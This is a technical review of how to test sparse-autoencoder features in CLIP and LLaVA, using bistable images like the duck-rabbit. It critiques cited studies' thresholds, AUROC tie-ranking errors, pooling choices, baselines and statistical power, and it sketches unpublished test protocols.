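The advice to use moderate sizes does not hold everywhere. On synCOCO, Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 features, though they scored lower than the other types. For SAEs on DINOv2, the decline was generally milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes. The largest SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained also had only 4,096 features, and their training datasets, CUB and COCO, are much smaller than ImageNet. On CUB, the reconstruction error of two types of SAE rose with dictionary size, a sign of overfitting. The average MonoSemanticity score on CLIP's last layer peaks at 3,072 features, so the two papers disagree much less on averages than a comparison with the best feature suggests.

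The feature with the highest MonoSemanticity score in a very wide SAE could be a poor choice for a test with ambiguous images. A duck feature that scores 1.00 may fire on two nearly identical photographs of ducks but not on any drawing of a duck. A feature with a lower score would be more useful if it fired on most ducks and stopped firing when someone edited the duck out of the picture.

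## Images with two readings as a test of CLIP

In PS-Eval, the context shows which meaning of "space" is intended, but a duck-rabbit image remains ambiguous because the same lines can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. If CLIP represents both readings, a good SAE should activate features for both at once.

Comparing top features would not work for images with two readings. Suppose a duck feature has a strength of 3.1 on the duck-rabbit drawing and a rabbit feature has 2.9, and tilting the drawing slightly swaps the two values. The top feature changes, although the SAE's feature strengths are almost the same. A test therefore has to identify the features for both readings on unambiguous images, then measure them all on the ambiguous one.

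CLIP also may not represent both readings. People see only one at a time and switch between them as they keep looking. CLIP processes the image once and could represent only the duck, in which case an SAE with only duck features active would be accurate.

### Which illusions have two readings

Minegishi and colleagues suggested starting with the illusions in *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir and colleagues, 2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about optical illusions and confusing scenes. *IllusionVQA* draws on the psychologist Richard Gregory's division of illusions into ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions. Only ambiguities, such as the duck-rabbit, have two readings. Equal lines that look unequal are a distortion, an impossible staircase is a paradox, and an edge that people see where none exists is a fiction.

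Few of the dataset's 435 items seem to have two readings. Seven are upside-down pictures, and another seven use positive and negative space, where the gaps between objects form a second picture. A further 45 contain hidden figures, some of which may be bistable, while others are probably only well camouflaged. Images with two readings therefore make up roughly 3% to 14% of the dataset, unless the other categories contain a few more.

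Each question in the dataset has one unambiguous answer, whereas this test needs a label for each reading of a bistable image. Shahgir and colleagues also removed illusions that OpenAI's GPT-4V could already describe, which probably excluded the most famous bistable figures.

Bistable images differ among themselves too, and not all of them suit a test of SAE features:

| What is ambiguous | Example | What the SAE would need |
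|---|---|---|
| The object | Duck-rabbit, young-old woman | Features for two things that compete for the same lines |
| Figure and background | Rubin's vase, which is also two faces | Features for two things in different parts of the picture |
| Depth | Necker cube, Schroeder stairs | Features for viewpoint, since the object stays the same |
| A hidden figure | A face among tree branches | Features for two things that may both really be there |
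| Orientation | A face that becomes another face upside down | Features for one thing at a time |

Ambiguous objects are the best images for this test. Rubin's vase is less suitable because CLIP has a separate activation for each patch, so vase features in the middle and face features at the sides could both be active without conflict.

### Benchmarks of bistable images

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 bistable images with a label for each reading. They measured how strongly twelve models, three of them versions of CLIP, favoured each label. Most models clearly preferred one reading, usually "two faces" for Rubin's vase and "duck" for the duck-rabbit. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on models other than CLIP, but rotating the image often changed the preference.

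The wording of the labels also mattered. One picture can be seen as either a beggar or a grimacing face, and the models shifted sharply towards the face when "panhandler" replaced "beggar". Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to "panhandler" being a less familiar word. A label-based measure of which reading CLIP favours therefore depends partly on how the labels are worded. SAE features have an advantage here because researchers can check whether they are active without naming the readings.

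The results for CLIP itself look unreliable. All three versions gave exactly the same probabilities on the original images, even though one of them came from a different organisation and was trained on different data. Separately trained networks almost never agree exactly, so a mistake in the code seems more likely than the paper's explanation, which attributes the similar behaviour of two of the versions to their shared architecture.

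An image that is ambiguous to people may not be ambiguous to a model. Panagopoulou and colleagues tested eight versions of Rubin's vase that 70 people had judged in an earlier study. People tended to see the vase in two of them, but the models didn't favor the vase in either.

In 2026, Ma and colleagues released AmbiBench, a much larger successor with 2,238 ambiguous images. According to Arohan Agate in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Ma's group also raised one model's accuracy from 29% to 42% by amplifying certain attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer). This shows that some heads affect how the model handles ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether SAE features separate the readings.

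### Both readings in CLIP's features

Agate examines SAE features using 83 bistable images: the 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from AmbiBench and one Necker cube drawn by a program. The SAE is a TopK model with 65,536 features, 32 of them active on each patch. It works on layer 22 of CLIP, whose output LLaVA-1.6 takes as its image input, and it explains 93% of the variance on ordinary web images.

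For 69 of the images, in six groups, Agate prepared single-reading controls, such as 26 images of ducks and 27 of rabbits. SDXL generated most of them, and a program drew the cubes and stairs. The study then used a measure called AUROC to find features that distinguish the two sets of controls. For a duck feature, AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen duck than on a randomly chosen rabbit, with ties counting as half. The study kept features with an AUROC of at least 0.85 that also responded more to the controls for their own reading than to 10,000 random patches from web images, then took the best 15 for each reading. Their median AUROC was at least 0.997 in every group, so they separate the controls almost perfectly.

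An earlier attempt at this step had a ranking error that could easily recur. SAE features are zero on most images, and the software broke ties by table position. If the ducks fill the first 26 rows and the rabbits the next 27, every rabbit gets a higher rank than every duck on a feature that never fires. The feature then looks like a perfect rabbit feature, when its AUROC should be 0.5. In one group, this error produced over 14,000 false features for one reading, and Agate noticed only after looking at the images that activated them.

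With the features chosen, let $A_D(x)$ be the average activation of the 15 duck features over all patches of image $x$, and $A_R(x)$ the same for the rabbit features. An image has both readings active if

$$A_D(x) > \underset{\text{rabbit controls}}{\text{median}} A_D \quad\text{and}\quad A_R(x) > \underset{\text{duck controls}}{\text{median}} A_R.$$

(The paper calls this superposition, but it is different from the superposition hypothesis.) By this rule, both readings are active in 50 of the 69 images (72%).

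### What to compare the 72% with

Zero is the wrong baseline for this rule, because about half of the unambiguous duck controls would count as having both readings active. A duck control will almost certainly exceed the duck threshold, because the duck features separate ducks from rabbits so well. About half of the duck controls will also exceed the rabbit threshold, because that threshold is the median for the duck controls.

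If bistable images behaved like the controls, we would expect about 34 or 35 of the 69 to pass, with a standard deviation of about 4. The actual number was 50, well above that, but the excess comes entirely from three of the groups. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the probability of at least as many passes as observed if each image had an even chance of passing.

| Group | Images | Both readings active | Probability at an even chance |
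|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 | 12 | 0.0002 |
| Necker cube | 14 | 13 | 0.0009 |
| Young-old woman | 8 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Hidden face | 15 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Face-vase | 16 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Schroeder stairs | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |

The first three groups pass in 32 of 34 cases. The other three pass in 18 of 35, or 51%, almost exactly the rate the controls would give. Dividing the groups after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but there is still no evidence here that CLIP's features show both readings of Rubin's vase.

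The probabilities also hold only if the images are independent, but the twelve duck-rabbits are versions of one figure. If something unrelated to ducks or rabbits puts one of them over both thresholds, it will probably put the others over too.

One possible explanation is the difference between drawings and photographs. The duck and rabbit controls are photographic, in settings such as ponds and fields, while the classic duck-rabbit is a drawing. A few of the chosen features may respond weakly to any drawing of an animal's head. The median activation of rabbit features on duck photographs is presumably tiny, so a weak response might exceed it, and a drawing of a horse could then pass both thresholds. The difference could also have the opposite effect, because a duck feature that depends on feathers or water may not activate on a line drawing. The SAE's explained variance of 93% comes from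 ordinary web images, so it doesn't show that the SAE reconstructs drawings well.

If more than half of the controls have an activation of exactly zero, the threshold is zero and fewer than half of the controls pass. The 72% would then be further above the controls' pass rate, but any activation above zero would count as a reading.

Agate acknowledges that the study lacks baselines with random features and with swapped readings. A random-feature baseline could use many pairs of randomly drawn 15-feature sets that fire on drawings as often as the real sets, with thresholds set in the same way. If both random sets in a pair were active in 11 of the 12 duck-rabbits on average, the real result of 12 out of 12 would be almost no evidence about ducks and rabbits. If the average were 3, the real result would be strong evidence that the chosen features respond to something specific in these figures,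 though the horse drawing would still be a useful check.

A version that takes less work would reuse the features Agate has already chosen for other groups. The duck-rabbit should not activate the features for vases or old women. If it activated them as often as it activates those for ducks and rabbits, the thresholds would be too low.

### Changing the caption

The study also examines why LLaVA's captions usually mention only one reading. Agate collected 40 captions for each image using neutral prompts such as "Describe this image". One reading clearly dominated the captions for 38 of the 83 images. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions named neither reading, for example by describing a Necker cube simply as a cube.

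For those ten, Agate then asked LLaVA to choose between the two readings. It always chose one, which Agate takes as evidence that information about the readings was available all along. This doesn't follow, because a model that was guessing would also choose one. Guessing would also produce LLaVA's nearly even split on the three Necker cubes.

To test whether CLIP's features influence the caption, Agate steered LLaVA by adding the average direction of a reading's 15 features to every patch, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. The test used only images with both readings active.

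| Group | Captions before steering | Steered towards | Weakest steering | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit (12 images) | 11 duck | Rabbit | 2 rabbit | 4 rabbit |
| Hidden face (10 images) | 3 face, 5 background | Face | 4 face | 6 face |
| Hidden face (10 images) | 3 face, 5 background | Background | 4 background | 5 background |
| Young-old woman (7 images) | 0 young, 0 old | Either | 0 | 0 |

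The 33% success rate for the duck-rabbit is 4 captions out of 12, and the weakest steering had already produced 2. Each setting has only one caption per image, so stronger steering added only 2 successful captions. Steering the hidden-face images towards the background did not change the number of successful captions.

From these results, Agate concludes that the model commits to a reading after the image leaves CLIP. The difference between 4 of 12 and 0 of 7 is too small to support much. If the two groups had the same underlying success rate, all four successes would still fall among the duck-rabbits about 13% of the time:

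$$\frac{\binom{12}{4}}{\binom{19}{4}} = \frac{495}{3876} \approx 0.13.$$

Another difference between the two figures is that a caption has to name the animal but can say "a woman" without giving her age. When steered, LLaVA mentioned dramatic eyelashes and a large hair accessory, so steering changed the caption even though it did not mention her age. A fairer test would steer the model while asking how old the woman is.

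The paper's three categories of behaviour don't quite match the steering experiment. According to the abstract, a forced choice gives an even split for the young-old woman, but in the detailed results only the Necker cubes give an even split, and Agate did not steer those.

Finally, the both-active rule ignores how strongly each reading is active. The duck features might exceed their threshold by a factor of ten while the rabbit features barely exceed theirs. Both readings would count as active, but LLaVA's preference for ducks could still start in CLIP.

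### New figures and matched controls

The duck-rabbit is over a century old and appears all over the internet, so a model could have learned what to say about it. To reduce this problem, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, made new figures with Visual Anagrams, a method by Geng and colleagues for generating pictures that change when someone turns them. It runs an image generator on two views of the same noisy image $z_t$. If $R$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, each denoising step uses the average of two noise predictions:

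$$\hat\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \text{duck}) + R^{-1}\epsilon_\theta(Rz_t, t, \text{rabbit})\right].$$

The image therefore looks more like a duck in one orientation, more like a rabbit in the other, and is ambiguous halfway between them.

Takatsuki and colleagues generated 100 candidates and had GPT-5-nano name the animal five times in each position. They kept the 50 images for which at least four of the five answers were correct in both positions. An image editor then drew a duck and a rabbit side by side in the style of each figure, and erasing one of the two animals gave the single-reading controls. Agate's study lacked such drawings. The team did not report checking the figures with people, so it is uncertain how many look bistable to a human viewer.

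The main models were five versions of LLaVA, all with the same type of CLIP encoder. As the figures rotated, each model's answers changed from one animal to the other for most figures. Four other models showed a similar pattern, with a usable turning point for 37 to 44 of the 50 figures, depending on the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers showed no such change for the side-by-side drawings, so rotation alone does not explain the change.

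At the turning point, the models still nearly always named a single animal. The table gives the range across the five versions of LLaVA:

| Image | Probability of answers naming several animals | Probability of "1" when asked for the number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| New ambiguous figures | 0–12% | 88–99% |
| Classic duck-rabbit | 0–7% | 88–99% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 98–100% | 0–3% |
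| Raven-bear, a figure-background image | 0–51% | 18–94% |

The side-by-side drawings make this result convincing because they show that the models can list two animals when two are present. A general tendency to list only one thing therefore doesn't explain why the models leave out the second reading. With the raven-bear, the three models least likely to count one object gave both animals a probability of 43–51%, while the other two named only one. This fits the idea that models can treat a figure-background image as a picture of two things.

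The model seems to retain information about the second reading even when its answer omits it. Takatsuki and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image patches after LLaVA's language model had received them. For the duck-rabbit, patches in some parts of the head produced "bird" and patches in other parts produced "rabbit". Setting one kind of patch to zero reduced the probability of the corresponding animal almost to zero. An SAE test should therefore not rely on captions to determine which readings CLIP represents.

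This agrees with Agate's finding that duck-rabbits activate both readings, though the method is different. It fits less well with the claim that the choice between readings happens only after CLIP. When the team rotated the figure or drew a red circle on it, the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches broadly followed the model's answer. This shows that the strength of the visual evidence matters, but it doesn't prove that the choice happens in CLIP, because the logit lens reads those patches inside the language model.

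A hint in the prompt can also favor one reading. Telling LLaVA-1.5-7B the first letter of one animal's name raised that animal's probability to 0.23–0.43 on the ambiguous figures. With the same kind of hint, the probability reached only 0.03–0.05 on drawings of only the other animal. The hint works mainly when the picture supports it, which is further evidence that both readings are available.

None of this tests an SAE, but it suggests that an SAE could pass Agate's test for an uninteresting reason. If one patch looks like a bill and another like a rabbit's mouth, features for these parts could both be active even if CLIP never represents the whole drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Agate averaged over all patches, which hides whether the features respond to separate parts or to the whole drawing.

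### What a fair image test needs

The experiments above suggest a set of control images, all drawn in the same style. Takatsuki and colleagues have made all of them except the horse, but nobody seems to have used the set with an SAE.

| Drawing | Duck features | Rabbit features | Likely problem if the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | Active | Inactive | Rabbit threshold too low, or features that mix the animals |
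| Rabbit | Inactive | Active | Duck threshold too low, or features that mix the animals |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | Active | Active | Features from photographs that don't work on drawings |
| Horse | Inactive | Inactive | Features that respond to any animal drawing |
| Duck-rabbit | Active | Active | CLIP has settled on one reading, or the SAE has lost the other |

The researcher should choose the features on one set of unambiguous drawings and set the thresholds on another. A threshold that only 5% of the opposite drawings exceed would be much better than the median. With a 5% threshold and ten independent bistable figures, finding both readings active in at least three would be surprising, since the probability would be about 1% if the figures behaved like the unambiguous drawings. With the median, both readings would have to be active in at least nine of the ten to be equally surprising.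 The stricter threshold needs more controls, because only one or two of 27 drawings would lie above it, so a single odd drawing could move it a long way.

The ten figures must be independent. Twelve versions of the duck-rabbit help show that a result holds across small changes in the drawing, but not that it holds for other pairs of animals. Visual Anagrams make it easy to add pairs without using famous images that a model may have memorised.

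Someone also has to check that the images are ambiguous. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, show why this can't be taken for granted. They mixed CLIP's text encodings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions and gave the mixtures to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produced 300 images. People and eight image classifiers then judged each image. If $\alpha$ is the share of rabbit in the mixture, the probability of the answer "rabbit" roughly follows the curve

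$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely and $\beta$ is how sharply the answers change around it.

$\alpha_0$ was closer to 0.5 for people than for the classifiers, which leaned towards the rabbit. For example, a classifier with invented values of $\alpha_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta = 15$ would call an equal mixture a rabbit 82% of the time. How closely the generator was set to follow the prompt also affected the results. Hu and colleagues found a similar difference between people and classifiers for mixtures of an elephant and a rabbit, although the classifiers' bias was smaller.

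Viewers can split evenly between two answers even when an image is not bistable. They may be guessing about a shapeless blob, or half may always see a duck and the other half always a rabbit. Many of the mixtures are also hybrids, and a creature with a bill and long ears should activate features for both animals without having two complete readings. It would help to ask each viewer whether they can see the duck and then whether they can see the rabbit, and to have them mark the bill and the ears.

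Those marks would also show where to look for the features. If the same lines form the bill and the ears, the patches containing those lines are the informative ones. Finding both sets of features active in those patches is better evidence of competing readings than finding one set active at the front of the head and the other at the back.

Rotating a Visual Anagram provides another test, because it changes the drawing's reading without changing its lines. As the drawing turns from duck to rabbit, CLIP's duck features should weaken and its rabbit features should strengthen. But tilting a drawing of an ordinary duck may also weaken the duck features, so the single-animal drawings need the same rotations for comparison.

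The test also needs a comparison with CLIP's raw activations, to check whether the SAE missed a reading or CLIP represented only one. One could train a linear classifier on these activations to detect rabbits in unambiguous drawings, with enough drawings of other animals that it doesn't simply learn "not a duck". If the classifier detects a rabbit in the duck-rabbit but the SAE's rabbit features stay inactive, the SAE has probably lost that reading. If the classifier doesn't detect a rabbit either, CLIP may not have represented one.

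As with PS-Eval, an SAE that passed all of this could still have polysemantic features, so a researcher would also have to check what else activates them in a large, varied set of ordinary images.

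## Turning the text score into a visual one

Even with fair prompts and drawings, PS-Eval's score can't be applied directly to images. It compares one top feature at one token, but an image gives the SAE hundreds of positions, each with its own top feature. A visual test therefore needs a rule for which positions to use and how to compare their features.

### Which part of the image to measure

The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.6 cuts an image into 576 patches and adds a class token. The SAEs of Surkov and colleagues on SDXL Turbo cover 256 grid locations in each of four blocks, which gives 4,096 activations per image over four steps.

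The choice of position matters because the number of active features can vary widely between them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph and colleagues list an SAE on the first layer of a small CLIP model that has about 57 active features at an average position but only 3.4 on the class token. (Their table also gives 2,863 active features per image, which is roughly 57 times the model's 50 positions, so it counts a feature once for each position where it fires.) The class token has had little chance to collect information by the first layer, so the gap may be smaller in later layers.

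Suppose an image shows a bat on a stone floor. It has 16 patches, and the bat covers four of them. The SAE has a feature for stone, one for wings and one for bright spots:

| Feature | Where it is active | Average over all patches | Maximum | Average over the bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Strength 2 on the 12 floor patches | **1.5** | 2 | 0 |
| Wing | Strength 3 on the four bat patches | 0.75 | 3 | **3** |
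| Bright spot | Strength 6 on one floor patch | 0.38 | **6** | 0 |

Each rule gives a different top feature. If we then replace the animal with a baseball bat, and the wing feature with an equally strong wood feature, the top feature changes only when we mask everything except the object. It stays the same when we average over the whole image or take the maximum, which would be an error under PS-Eval's rule.

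The choice matters in real SAEs too. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) links features for whole images to features for patches, and tests whether the links match objects' actual parts. The method had an $F_1$ of 0.893 with averaging over patches, but only 0.36 with the maximum, because it then found only 22.5% of the valid links. This doesn't show that averaging is the right rule for bats, but it shows how much can depend on a detail that is easy to leave out of a paper. Some studies use both rules. For example, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum over patches to get a feature's value for an image, but the average to choose the images that represent the feature.

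Masking seems the best choice for objects, and Surkov and colleagues already used a segmentation model to find them in RIEBench. Masking does not isolate the object completely, because attention moves information between patches. A feature that is active on the bat may partly reflect the floor, so it still helps to use the same floor in both images. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a score for how much a CLIP feature depends on the wider image.

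If someone does average over a whole image, they should leave out the class token. In a language model, a single special position can outweigh all the others. Noël (2026) found in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that including the start-of-text marker changed one SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5.

### When the SAE determines the location

Taking the maximum has a further problem, which is the main subject of Noël's paper. To test whether a feature matters, researchers often remove it at one token and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. If the feature has strength $a_f$ and direction $d_f$, they replace the activation $h_t$ with

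$$h_t - a_f d_f.$$

They usually do this at the token where the feature is most active. But that token depends on the SAE, so two SAEs may be tested at different tokens.

Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and six on Gemma-3-1B. Within each model, all six started from the same random weights and differed in one training choice, so a given feature should mean the same thing in all of them. But two SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. This is more than chance (3.5% for Gemma-2-2B) but far less than a comparison between SAEs requires. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the amount of text grew sixteenfold.

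Noël then measured how much of the variation in these effects looks like disagreement between SAEs about particular features:

| Model | Each SAE's own tokens | Same tokens for all SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the location. The size of the improvement depends somewhat on the rule for picking shared tokens, since another reasonable rule left 6.3% in the second model. The SAEs in this experiment also had little training data. But the underlying problem also appears in Google's released SAEs for Gemma. Noël compared six of them, and no two had the same most active token for more than 48% of their matched features.

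These experiments measure the effects of removing features in language models, so the percentages won't carry over to a comparison of top features in images. The same problem should still arise, because one SAE's strongest activation might be on the wing and another's on the floor. A mask made from the picture alone avoids this by giving every SAE the same location.

The researcher can also introduce a bias by trying many locations. Four blocks, four denoising steps and three pooling rules make 48 combinations. With 400 pairs, the accuracy of an SAE that is blind to the object has a standard deviation of 0.025. If the 48 results were independent, the best of them would average about

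$$0.5 + 2.2 \times 0.025 \approx 0.555.$$

Real results would overlap a lot, so the bias would be smaller, but it's easy to avoid by choosing the location on a separate set of pairs.

### Comparing sets of features

Minegishi and colleagues suggested comparing more than the top feature. A simple way to do this is to take the few strongest features in each image and calculate their overlap as Filus and Pokuciński do, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets.

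Two pictures can be compared by the overlap between their four strongest features, which is the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features across both. One picture of the animal might have wing (strength 3.1), fur (2.9), ear and claw, and another might have fur (3.1), wing (2.9), ear and eye. Their top features differ, but they share three of five distinct features, an overlap of 0.6. A picture of the animal and one of a club might share only their top feature, "dark object". That is one of seven distinct features, an overlap of about 0.14.

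Here is an invented result for 200 pairs, with a threshold of 0.4:

| | Same-object pairs | Different-object pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature, overlap above 0.4 | 55 | 10 |
| Same top feature, overlap below 0.4 | 5 | 40 |
| Different top feature, overlap above 0.4 | 25 | 15 |
| Different top feature, overlap below 0.4 | 15 | 35 |

The same pairs give two quite different scores:

| Rule | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | $F_1$ |
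|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Overlap | 80 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Both rows use the same SAE. The overlap rule scores higher because it uses more of the information in the SAE, so the higher score is not evidence of cleaner features. The rule also needs a threshold, and fitting it on the test pairs would inflate the score. AUROC avoids the threshold by measuring the probability that a random same-object pair has a higher overlap than a random different-object pair.

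Each set should contain the same number of features for every SAE. Taking all active features would favour some designs over others, since one SAE might have 30 active at a location and another 500. It would also give far too much weight to features that are barely active.

### Zeros and tied ranks

AUROC is also useful for finding individual features, such as those that separate ducks from rabbits, but SAE activations are mostly zero. Agate's SAE for CLIP has 32 of 65,536 features active at each patch, so 99.95% of the values there are zero. The AUROC then depends on how the software ranks equal values.

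Agate's ranking error affected all six groups of images. Each group had between 9,551 and 14,636 false candidates for the second reading but only 121 to 297 for the first. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* describes the fix, which is to give tied values the average of the ranks they occupy.

The error can even reverse a feature's meaning. Suppose a feature fires on three of 26 ducks and on none of 27 rabbits, and the ducks come first in the table. There are $26 \times 27 = 702$ duck-rabbit pairs. The three active ducks beat every rabbit, which gives 81 wins, and the other 621 pairs are ties. Counting ties as half gives

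$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{duck}} = \frac{81 + 310.5}{702} \approx 0.56,$$

a weak duck feature. If the software ranks the inactive ducks below the rabbits, those 621 ties become losses, and the value falls to $81/702 \approx 0.12$. Read the other way round, this is an AUROC of 0.88 for rabbits. The feature passes Agate's threshold of 0.85 as a rabbit feature although it has never fired on a rabbit.

Shuffling the rows and repeating the calculation would expose the error, because a correct AUROC doesn't depend on row order. Top features need a similar check. If no feature is active inside the mask in either image, common software returns the first feature in the dictionary for both, and the pair counts as having the same top feature. These pairs should be counted separately.

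### Baselines

An SAE that always has the same top feature gets an accuracy of 0.5, so any visual score should at least beat that. Overlap needs a harder baseline. An untrained TopK SAE compares each activation with thousands of random directions and keeps the closest ones. Two similar activations will be close to many of the same directions, so they will have a high overlap even without training. Pictures of the same kind of object probably have similar activations, so an untrained SAE could score rather well on them.

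| Baseline | What it would mean if the SAE did no better |
|---|---|
| Untrained SAE with equally many active features | The score comes from the similarity of the activations, not from what the SAE learned |
| The model's own neurons, with the same rule | The SAE is no improvement on what it is supposed to replace |
| Cosine similarity of the activations | The SAE adds no information about the object, though its features may be easier to read |
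| SAE trained on a network with random weights | Differences in the pixels may be enough to pass |
| Random sets of trained features (for bistable images) | The chosen features are no more specific than others |

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the random-weights baseline for language models. SAEs on the trained model generally scored much higher than the baseline, except on one metric. Klotz and colleagues showed that a visual test can be strict enough, since their TAPAScore dropped almost to zero for the untrained SAE.

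A partly trained SAE is a stronger baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, freezes either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trains the rest. When a classifier could use five features, these SAEs did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. If an SAE with a frozen decoder did about as well as a fully trained one on pairs of bats, the learned directions would hardly matter for the score.

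### How many pairs a test needs

A weak effect needs a lot of pairs. Suppose an SAE's true accuracy is 55%, and we want an 80% chance of finding that it differs from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent pairs we need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The number falls quickly as the effect grows:

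| True accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 66% | 75 |

PS-Eval's 1,112 pairs are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 55% from chance, but not an accuracy of 52%. The hypothetical 200 pairs above are too few to distinguish the top-feature accuracy of 55% from chance.

Extra seeds don't solve this, because image pairs from the same prompt pair tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ image pairs per prompt pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the required number of image pairs grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the test needs about 2,900 image pairs from 290 prompt pairs.

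It is best to compare two SAEs on the same pairs. Only pairs that one SAE gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the accuracies are 65% and 70% and the SAEs differ in this way on a quarter of the pairs, the test again needs about 780 pairs. If they differ on a tenth, it needs about 310.

### Noise from the benchmark

Statistical power only covers the choice of pairs. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models, and found that a score can also change when the SAE and the task stay the same.

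Chanin first ran the tests five times on one SAE with different random seeds. For sae-probes, which trains small classifiers on the features, the standard deviation was 0.2% of the score. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important to one category and checks that this hurts the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. Its standard deviation was as high as 23% of the score among the main results. In the TPP version with the 23% figure, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, and the average score was only 0.094.

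The audit also uses artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where the true features are known. The least trustworthy test on these activations was spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures how well switching off features removes a misleading association from a classifier. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, scores on some versions of both TPP and SCR got worse as the SAEs trained for longer.

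Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant won with each seed. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly separated the variants, and four of those just measure reconstruction.

The most reliable test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets, while the older version of the same idea uses five. This suggests that a visual benchmark should add more words and objects before it adds more images of each. It also suggests rerunning the whole test with new seeds before trusting a small difference between SAEs.

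Using several metrics may not resolve the question. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test originally used on language models. In their version, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, and a language model then uses that description to predict where the feature will fire. The resulting score did not correlate with standard scores for vision SAEs, including the MonoSemanticity score, and those standard scores did not correlate with each other.

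### Differences between training runs

Retraining the SAE introduces more variation. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on CLIP three times each with different seeds. They matched every feature in one run to a feature in another, one to one, so that the directions were as similar as possible overall. These are the averages for SAEs with 12,288 features, of which about 128 are active at a time:

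| Type | Cosine similarity of matched directions | Correlation of matched activations |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

ConSDL, the paper's own method, has no encoder. It searches for the best feature strengths for each input, which takes much more computation. A different table gives ConSDL's correlation as 0.66 in what looks like the same setting, so the exact figure depends on how one measures it. iSAE is a TopK variant also designed for consistency, and MP-SAE picks features one at a time.

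The low figures for Matryoshka SAEs matter here because much of the evidence about CLIP features comes from that type of SAE. About 4,000 of the ReLU SAE's 12,288 features had a close match in the other runs. A duck feature from one run may therefore have no close match in the next.

This doesn't necessarily change the overall score, since two SAEs could divide up birds differently and still distinguish a duck from a rabbit equally well. But a result from one SAE, such as Agate's for the duck-rabbit, could depend on which features that run happened to learn. Features that are consistent across runs could still be wrong, since a training method could make the same mistake every time. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, however, SAEs that agreed across runs also tended to recover more of the true features.

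### Looking for a second meaning

None of this shows what else activates a feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a method for text that would be easy to adapt to images. A person or a language model sees four examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the examples came from the strongest tenth of activations. A language model's scores for the same 105 features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

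If a feature fires equally often on bats and on onion soup, half the questions will have three active examples of one kind and one of the other. The odd example then looks as much like an intruder as the real intruder does, so accuracy should fall. A rarer second meaning is harder to detect. If soup makes up only 5% of the examples, all four will show bats $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time. Sampling weak activations separately, as Paulo and Belrose do, helps if the second meaning appears among them.

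### A protocol for prompts

Nobody has published or run this protocol or the image protocol below. Both are based on the experiments and problems above, and their numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Take the 171 homonyms of Kaskov and colleagues. Set aside 31 for choosing settings and keep 140 for the test.
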